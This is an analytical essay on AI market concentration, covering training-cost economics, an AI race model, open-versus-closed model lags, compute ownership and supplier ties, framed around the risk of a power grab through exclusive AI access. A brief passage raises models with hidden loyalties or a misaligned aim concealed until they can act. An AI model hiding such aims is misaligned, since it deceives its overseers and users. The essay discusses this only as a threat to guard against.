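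Real industries behave roughly as Sutton predicted. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that markets where firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research have a higher minimum level of concentration than other markets, and that this minimum falls more slowly as the market grows. Customers don't necessarily suffer. In Ford and Stern's example, quality rises much faster than price, so customers get a better deal from fewer suppliers. But having fewer suppliers would be a problem for anyone relying on a large number of developers to prevent concentrated control.

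### Does AI fit?

Training budgets have risen. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that training a frontier model then cost about $100 million, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the cost would likely reach $5–10 billion per model by 2025–2026. Independent analysis put the growth in training costs at about 2.4 times a year.

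The number of developers then depends on whether the market (S) grows faster than costs (F). Suppose the market supports five developers today and F grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. If S doubles each year, the market supports only two developers after five years. If S triples each year, it supports nine. A modest difference in growth rates can therefore greatly change the number of developers, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

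Sutton's argument is a reason to doubt the figure of nine. If the market tripled every year, each developer would have more to gain from a better model and would probably raise its budget to match. Developers can do this with some confidence because they have found fairly regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance.

Goldstein and Salib think that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and estimate that serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, so on these figures a $1 billion investment is hardly a barrier to entry. But frontier developers lose money overall, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to spending on research, development and growth. In Sutton's account, much of that spending is the fixed cost.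 A company that stopped it would make a profit for a while and then fall behind the frontier.

A better argument is that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so γ would be high and the market could support perhaps five to seven developers. This estimate holds only if customers value a model in proportion to its test scores. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be worth far more if it can now do a job without supervision, and γ would then be lower than an estimate based on test scores.

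Recent history doesn't settle the question. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. It is still above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration that US agencies adopted in 2023. A growing market with falling concentration fits both the simple entry model and the early part of Ford and Stern's curve, before the number of firms peaks.

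Prices suggest that AI is two markets. Du found that the price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models showed almost no trend. Many developers can compete in the market for cheap models, mostly on price, while Sutton's argument applies to the market for flagship models.

### Cheap followers

A developer can enter the market without building the best model. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $125 million in two years. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research needed to make the model so cheap.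 Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now build on DeepSeek's methods.

They compare this with the railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a rival could have built a second line a few years after the first and undercut it, and the railways would have been much less of a monopoly.

Open weights reduce the cost of entry further, because a company can adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. The data that large developers collect from their users is another barrier, but it seems to matter less than it once did. Developers now improve their models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, which requires well-designed problems more than millions of users.

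Customers can also switch developers. Many business users reach a model through a standard software connection, and some services offer several developers' models for one fee. Switching can quickly hurt a leading developer, as DeepSeek showed in early 2025. It began selling a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, for $0.55 per million tokens (small pieces of text), while OpenAI's equivalent cost $15. Du concludes that OpenAI's high price had reflected market power more than cost.

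Developers can resist competition. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which, if entry is expensive enough, an established developer can keep a rival out by limiting how open its AI model is, and can then charge a monopoly price. Korinek and Vipra write that many people stay with a product out of habit.

All these forces make a given level of capability cheaper, but developing the most capable models keeps getting more expensive. A developer six months behind the leader is close enough to keep prices down, but may be too far behind to restrain a leader whose capability doubles every month.

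### Who owns the suppliers

Even if the market supports many developers, they may all depend on a few companies for chips, computing power and access to customers. Korinek and Vipra call mergers or close contracts between these companies and developers a major risk to competition. A cloud company that also builds AI could refuse computing power to a rival developer or charge it more. OpenAI asked the investors in its October 2024 funding round, including the chip maker Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Mergers can also help customers, because a combined company adds one profit margin to the price instead of two.

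A May 2025 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts Google, which had its own data centres, models, data and phone software, with Anthropic, which mostly depended on other companies for computing power and distribution. OpenAI, a new developer, reached the frontier only by tying itself to Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world. ChatGPT's success left OpenAI with huge computing bills, and in January 2023 it accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft. In return, it made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promised it 75 percent of its profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment, and 49 percent afterwards.

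CSET wants the government to keep the market contestable, which means new firms can enter and leave fairly easily. It recommends more competition among providers of computing power, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open channels for selling AI products.

The brief's historical example is AT&T, which once had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the answering machine, but AT&T kept it off the market for fear of damaging its telephone business. An antitrust settlement in 1956 made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents, and other companies turned many of them into products. The example suggests that a dominant AI developer might also keep its best work to itself, and a coup through exclusive access would start that way.

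Contestability protects customers from high prices better than it protects citizens from a company that uses its AI to seize power. A new firm can win a monopolist's customers even if it enters a year after prices rise, but a rival that is still a year from entering can't prevent a seizure of power.

### Whether some market power is good

Economists have found that innovation tends to rise with competition up to a point and then fall. A firm without rivals has little reason to improve, while a firm with too many can't earn enough from an invention to pay for making it. Goldstein and Salib accept this pattern, as does CSET, but they disagree about where AI is on the curve.

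Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry's current level of competition may be close to ideal. About four companies compete at the frontier, where they might earn unusually high profits for a few months before cheaper followers catch up. Those profits fund the next advance, which the companies need to stay ahead of the followers. Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave the industry's structure alone for now, and they particularly oppose treating AI as a public utility, with one approved supplier and prices set by the state. CSET expects the industry to become less competitive if nobody intervenes, because the largest technology companies control what newcomers need.

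Falling prices support Goldstein and Salib's view. They point out that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens in early 2025, while the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August. Du's finding about flagship prices is a reason not to generalise from that one comparison. CSET's worry is mostly about the future, so low prices today don't refute it.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1 percent, roughly what American grocery stores earn, so none of them has market power. Goldstein and Salib still call the companies "immensely powerful". This concession matters to anyone who treats competition as a safeguard against concentrated control, because even with a thin margin, a company that spends $9.9 trillion a year decides what a huge amount of computing power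 does.

### A race in which safety costs time

More developers could also increase the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team that takes fewer precautions finishes sooner.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a number μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

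Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains seε/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because its own victory becomes more dangerous. The teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), so it grows with the number of teams and with their hostility. It shrinks as μ rises, because winning then depends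 more on skill and less on reducing safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake it only by taking even bigger risks. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, because at that level the runner-up would find overtaking too dangerous to be worthwhile. The danger is greatest when the race is close, so the small gaps between developers that reassured Sacks would be a cause for alarm in this model.

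The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show how the risk of disaster changes when the number of teams rises from two to five.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little, high hostility (μ = 1, e = 1) | Skill matters little, medium hostility (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | Skill matters a lot, medium hostility (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% to 80% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 0% |
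| Only its own | 67% to 83% | 56% to 72% | 3% to 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% to 83% | 42% to 67% | 10% to 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. In the table, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability than when they know their own or everyone's. Knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own in the middle column, but more dangerous in the last.

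Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A single team would have no rivals to beat and so no reason to cut corners, but it would also have the only powerful AI. Forethought warned about this outcome when it considered a merger of the Western AI projects. The model can't be used to compare the two dangers, because any working AI counts as a success in it, whatever the winner does with the AI. Secrecy also makes most versions of the race safer, but rivals who don't know what a developer is doing can't stop it from taking control.

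The model also assumes that finishing first is extremely valuable. If a lead is worth little, developers gain little by cutting corners to get one. Abiri (2025) makes this argument about races between states in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reasoning that technological leads now vanish within months. But a developer that expects a small lead to become decisive has a strong reason to hurry, even if the expectation is wrong.

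There is some evidence that AI companies hurry. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place on a popular leaderboard. This shows that rivals affect when a company releases its models, but not that OpenAI skipped any safety tests. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down fits the model better.

Precautions may not always slow a developer down, however. Abiri points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and writes that companies find that well-designed rules streamline development. This is weak evidence about frontier AI, where a thorough safety test can still delay a release.

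Customers give developers another reason to be careful, since few businesses would knowingly pay for an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Competition can therefore reward a developer for fixing faults that customers would notice, but not for finding a hidden loyalty, or a misaligned aim in a model that behaves well until it has the chance to act on it.

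## Market data: how many developers there are and how far apart they stand

By the more generous economic estimates, the market can support perhaps five to seven frontier developers. Whether that many exist today depends on how good a model must be for its maker to count as a frontier developer.

In mid-July 2026, six developers had a model above 50 on an index that combines several benchmarks, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Anthropic's best model scored 60, OpenAI's 59, Moonshot AI's 57 and SpaceXAI's 54, while Z.ai's and Meta's each scored 51. Three developers would have passed a threshold of 55, and two a threshold of 58. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers were at the top of the index.

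The index changes too, because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaces old benchmarks with harder ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July but 50 on the version introduced in September. On the new version, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. Under the old threshold, the number of developers that qualified would have fallen by four in two months because the tests had become harder. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of companies near the frontier but says it has no formal criteria for including them.

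Time is a steadier measure of the gaps between developers than points are. The table sorts developers by how long ago, as of early December 2026, a public model first matched their best model.

| Distance behind the leader | American | Chinese | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about three months | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | None |
| About three to six months | Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Muse Wonder 1.0), probably Google (Gemini 4) and SpaceXAI (Grok 4.7) | None | None |
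| Further back, with notable open-weight models | Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines (Inkling 2 Mini) | Z.ai (GLM-5.3), Alibaba (Qwen3.8), DeepSeek (V4 Pro), MiniMax (M3), Xiaomi (MiMo V2.5 Pro) | Mistral (Mistral Large 4), France |

So three developers are within about three months of the leader, and seven are within about six months. All seven except Anthropic have released open-weight models. Moonshot and Amazon publish the weights of their models in the table, while OpenAI, Meta, Google and SpaceXAI have published the weights of other models. That makes 14 developers with notable open-weight models, and more if we count the research groups that Lambert lists in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture he gave at Harvard in October.

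Only Moonshot's and Amazon's positions come from a published calculation. OpenAI belongs near the top because GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Artificial Analysis index in second place in November. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored just below Claude Fable 5, so it was about as capable as the model Anthropic was selling in June. Meta has since released Muse Wonder.

The current positions of Google and SpaceXAI are less clear, because both have released newer models since Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked SpaceXAI fourth and Google seventh in early September. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, allows a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on the general index in September. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower. Both gaps were under two percentage points, and the best model passed only 10.8 percent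 of its attempts, so these results are weak evidence of where either company ranks.

Small changes to the cut-offs would also change which companies are in each row. A strict 90-day limit would exclude Moonshot, leaving two American companies in the first row. Amazon joined the second row on 1 December, when it released Ergo, and would leave it about ten days later under a strict six-month limit.

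Six of the seven leading developers are American and one is Chinese. If each government took control of its own country's developers, two governments would control all seven.

### Entries, exits and a merger

Some of these names are recent. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. SpaceXAI was formed when Elon Musk's rocket company merged with xAI, which made the earlier Grok models, so the merger did not reduce the number of developers.

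A developer can leave the frontier without closing or merging, as Google did. In April 2026 its best model was level with Anthropic's and three points behind OpenAI's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By July Google was missing from the list of six developers scoring above 50, and then it returned with Gemini 4. Mistral, the only European developer in the table, is much further from the top. Raschka's (2026) gallery of AI models gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 on the newest version of the index, on which OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first two places.

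### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose developers don't release the weights. It defines an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high.

The scores come from an index designed to stay consistent over time. Artificial Analysis builds it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Analysts can then place two models on one scale even if the models were evaluated on different tests.

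On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It has grown by 29 days since then, because a model that doesn't change falls one day further behind every day. Lags measured on release day therefore make followers look closer than they usually are. A developer that released a new model every four months, each matching a model then two months old, would be two months behind on release day, six months behind just before its next release, and four months behind on average.

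The method also measures only how old Kimi K3.1 Pro's current level of ability is, not how long an open-weight model will need to match Fable 5.2. If Anthropic released a vastly better model tomorrow, Kimi's measured lag would grow by one day, just as it would without the release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 had just matched a 3.4-month-old model but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of it.

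People use the lag to reassure themselves, but it wouldn't show a sudden jump by the leader until months later, and that is the event that would worry them most.

### Why other measurements give different answers

Other analysts have used different tests and different ways of averaging. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own general index over the months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's time horizons. Epoch also has a separate estimate for cybersecurity, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

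*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the programming test WeirdML, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did. CAISI used nine benchmarks to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models.

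| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
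| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because of timing. Raschka measures one model on one day, a month after a strong release, while Epoch's average includes weeks when open-weight developers had nothing new. The choice of model also matters because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the Kimi models.

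Results also depend on the kind of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users see. Until then, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubted that its launch scores showed real parity.

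Within a week of Kimi K3's launch, the British and American testing institutes found a clear gap between its cyber capabilities and those of the strongest models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

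In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares GLM-5.2 with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to repeat them. That may be one reason Epoch's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

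A model that is months behind the leading ones can still be powerful. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a bigger problem for arguments that rely on a short lag. When the questions are public, a model may have seen them in training, or its developer may have tuned it for them. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of this than the large closed companies. If the team is right, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, and the gap on real work may be larger still, since the large companies get more feedback from business customers.

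However, other errors could make the figure of eight to ten months too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those hosts sometimes serve open-weight models badly. Closed models are also tested more often, which gives them more chances to cross a threshold early with a lucky score. OpenAI had access to one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which may have inflated closed models' results. Still, CAISI reached a similar figure with a set of tests that included two its staff had reason to think no developer had trained on.

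### Is the gap closing?

Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. These are a few prominent releases, so a different selection could show a different pattern.

Broader measures disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly, to four. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. But in hacking, the lag has shortened. AISI measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and more recently estimated it at four to seven months.

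Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think a single trend line is the wrong way to look at the gap between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, their August article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into an early period of scaling up, a period of models that reason before answering, and the current period of agents, which carry out long tasks. Each period begins when a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method. Others then work out what it did, often with help from distillation, and catch up. By their measurements, each catch-up takes half as long as the last.

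Three periods give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend. The result also depends on which model marks the start of each period. More importantly, Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of a period, and by then the closed developers have usually released better models.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, expects them to constantly trail closed ones in performance. His September guide to the debate, *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026), recommends his own essay on "perpetual catch-up", which argues this. His view is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding, because followers could copy each new method faster than the one before and still never lead, as long as closed developers keep finding new methods first.

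Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in roughly 11 months. It estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models would start 0.8 doublings behind and gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month. But METR's newer estimate, based on harder tasks, is that task length doubles every 3.6 months. If closed models keep up that pace and open-weight models stay at 3.9 months, the gap in task length will grow.

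For the past two years, the best open-weight models have been roughly two to ten months behind the leading models, with the gap varying more by choice of test than over time. Market data can't show how much a lag of this size would matter if progress sped up sharply.

### The leaders, and the models nobody outside can test

The top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are closer to each other than to most of the companies behind them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog that both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. If one company were far ahead in mathematics, they probably wouldn't both have had a proof ready that day. But the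 release dates don't show when each company found its proof, and one may have rushed to release its proof after hearing about the other's.

All the lags above exclude unreleased models. Moonshot presumably has some too, so the true gap could be narrower or wider than the public one. The true gap is the relevant one for the risk of a coup through exclusive access, because the plotters would be using a model that nobody else could test.

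### What open weights guarantee

Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software. Lambert's lecture lists several fully open models, including the OLMo models he helped to build, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public project that released its weights, data and training code. None of these is near the frontier. Without the data and code, outsiders can run and modify a model but can't rebuild it or search its training material for signs of a hidden loyalty.

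Running a large model takes expensive hardware as well. Just holding GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters in memory, at one byte each, takes ten 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips, and holding DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.7 trillion takes 22. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server is ten index points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points behind. But small models are improving quickly. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new releases, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters.

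People without such hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, though they then depend on the host. Licences also limit what hosts can do. Lambert points out that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back. AISI treats this as a danger, because users can remove the safeguards, and defenders may have only a few months before attackers get today's hacking abilities without today's restrictions. But it also protects against concentrated control. Whatever happens to Moonshot, people who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and have the chips to run it will keep an AI about as good as the best public model of early September 2026. Lambert lists fear of concentrated power among the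 main reasons people support open models.

That protection loses value as the frontier advances, unless somebody releases the weights of newer models, and developers don't have to. Meta led open-weight AI in 2024 with Llama, but Epoch's records list its first Muse Spark model, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. An open version came later. Alibaba has released many Qwen models but kept some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Even when a developer promises to release weights, they can arrive after the model's launch. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, it said the weights would follow by the 27th, and Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote "If weights are released" in its review.

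Governments could also interfere. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Chip export rules may slow the Chinese developers who now make the best open-weight models, and the Chinese government could stop them from publishing weights at all. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model from outside China would then be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would grow from about three months to about six. It would have been longer before Ergo's release on 1 December.

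## Market data: who holds the chips, the computing power and the money

Developers with equally good models may still differ greatly in compute, and so in power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used in December 2025 by the five American developers that had the most, counting both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
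|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other work. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which tripled in both 2024 and 2025 to reach 1.9 gigawatts. A developer with a million H100-equivalents, roughly Meta's total, could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

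The squares of the five shares add up to an HHI of about 2,200, the same concentration as a market split equally among about four and a half firms. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the index would be about 2,800.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, according to ION Analytics. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept the guidelines. Even a merger of the two smallest labs, Meta's and SpaceXAI's, would raise the HHI by about 330 points.

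However, the HHI for any five companies is at least 2,000, so a list of only five will always exceed 1,800. The result depends mostly on how many companies the list includes. Epoch's list leaves out Amazon, every Chinese developer and everyone who uses AI chips for something other than a frontier model.

### Most AI compute is elsewhere

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that the same five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38 percent of those. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had 51 percent.

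Smaller developers and people running open-weight models probably use much of the remaining compute. AI chips also run models for generating images and video, for biology research and for selecting the posts and advertisements people see. If the five developers used 38 percent and a great many small users shared the remainder, the HHI for all AI compute in use would be only about 330.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about 25 percent. Those shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, of at least 1,100.

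Ownership may be the most useful of the three measures for assessing concentrated control, because an owner can move its chips from one job to another. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, and DeepMind was using perhaps a third of them. If a few months' lead in AI suddenly became very valuable, Google could more than double DeepMind's compute without buying more chips, by taking them back from its advertising systems and from cloud customers as their contracts ended. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do the same because they own very few chips.

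Compute spread across many small clusters is also harder to use for one purpose. Its owners could run open-weight models to defend themselves, but they would struggle to pool their chips to train a frontier model.

### If two companies grow faster than the rest

The share of compute outside the largest developers may shrink quickly. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five.

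The table shows how much the result depends on the two growth rates.

| Growth of the top two per year | Growth of the world total per year | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times (Epoch's illustration) | 41% | 84% |
| 4 times | 2.6 times | 59% | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 29% | 41% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 20% | 20% |

Newer data support growth rates within this range. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

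Spending and compute don't grow at exactly the same rate, though. Each dollar usually buys more computing power every year because chips improve, but scarcity can make it buy less. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's buying was the most likely cause. The two companies would also take compute from everyone else by pushing prices above what smaller users can pay.

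Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen sooner than in Epoch's illustration. He forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts of capacity this year, 50 next year and 70 the year after, with the two companies taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would outperform everything already installed.

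That reasoning doesn't quite support his conclusion. The buyers of the other half of the new capacity get the same better chips, and two companies that start with less than half of the total and take half of all additions can approach 50 percent but never pass it. Patel's forecast therefore holds only if their share of additions keeps rising in 2028. That could well happen, but the figures on chip performance don't show it.

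Neither forecast trend can continue for long, because once the two companies use most of the existing compute, they can grow only about as fast as the industry does. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the whole industry would have to more than double that spending every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

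If two companies held 84 percent of compute, each might still restrain the other. But if they cooperated, or if one government directed both, the number of developers would matter much less, because everyone else would share the remaining 16 percent.

### Rivals who rent from each other

Many rival AI developers are each other's suppliers, but the claim that rivals would stop a takeover assumes they are independent. The table covers the six American developers within about six months of the leader. It uses Epoch's research on who rents from whom and, for Anthropic, the company's own filings.

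| Developer | Rents compute from these frontier rivals | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX | Microsoft, CoreWeave |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Google | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Meta | Google | Oracle, CoreWeave, its own data centres |
| Google | SpaceX | Mostly its own data centres |
| Amazon | None reported | Its own data centres |
| SpaceXAI | None reported | Mostly its own data centres |

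Four of the six companies rent computing power from at least one of the others, and Google supplies three of them. In 2026 SpaceX rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that had provided roughly half of the compute behind Grok. Moving that many chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures would raise the HHI among the five from about 2,200 to about 2,360, though SpaceX has been expanding a second site.

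Money also flows from suppliers to developers. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing power over a decade, while Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and took an option to invest up to $20 billion more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that some of Anthropic's shareholders and lenders also sell it computing power.

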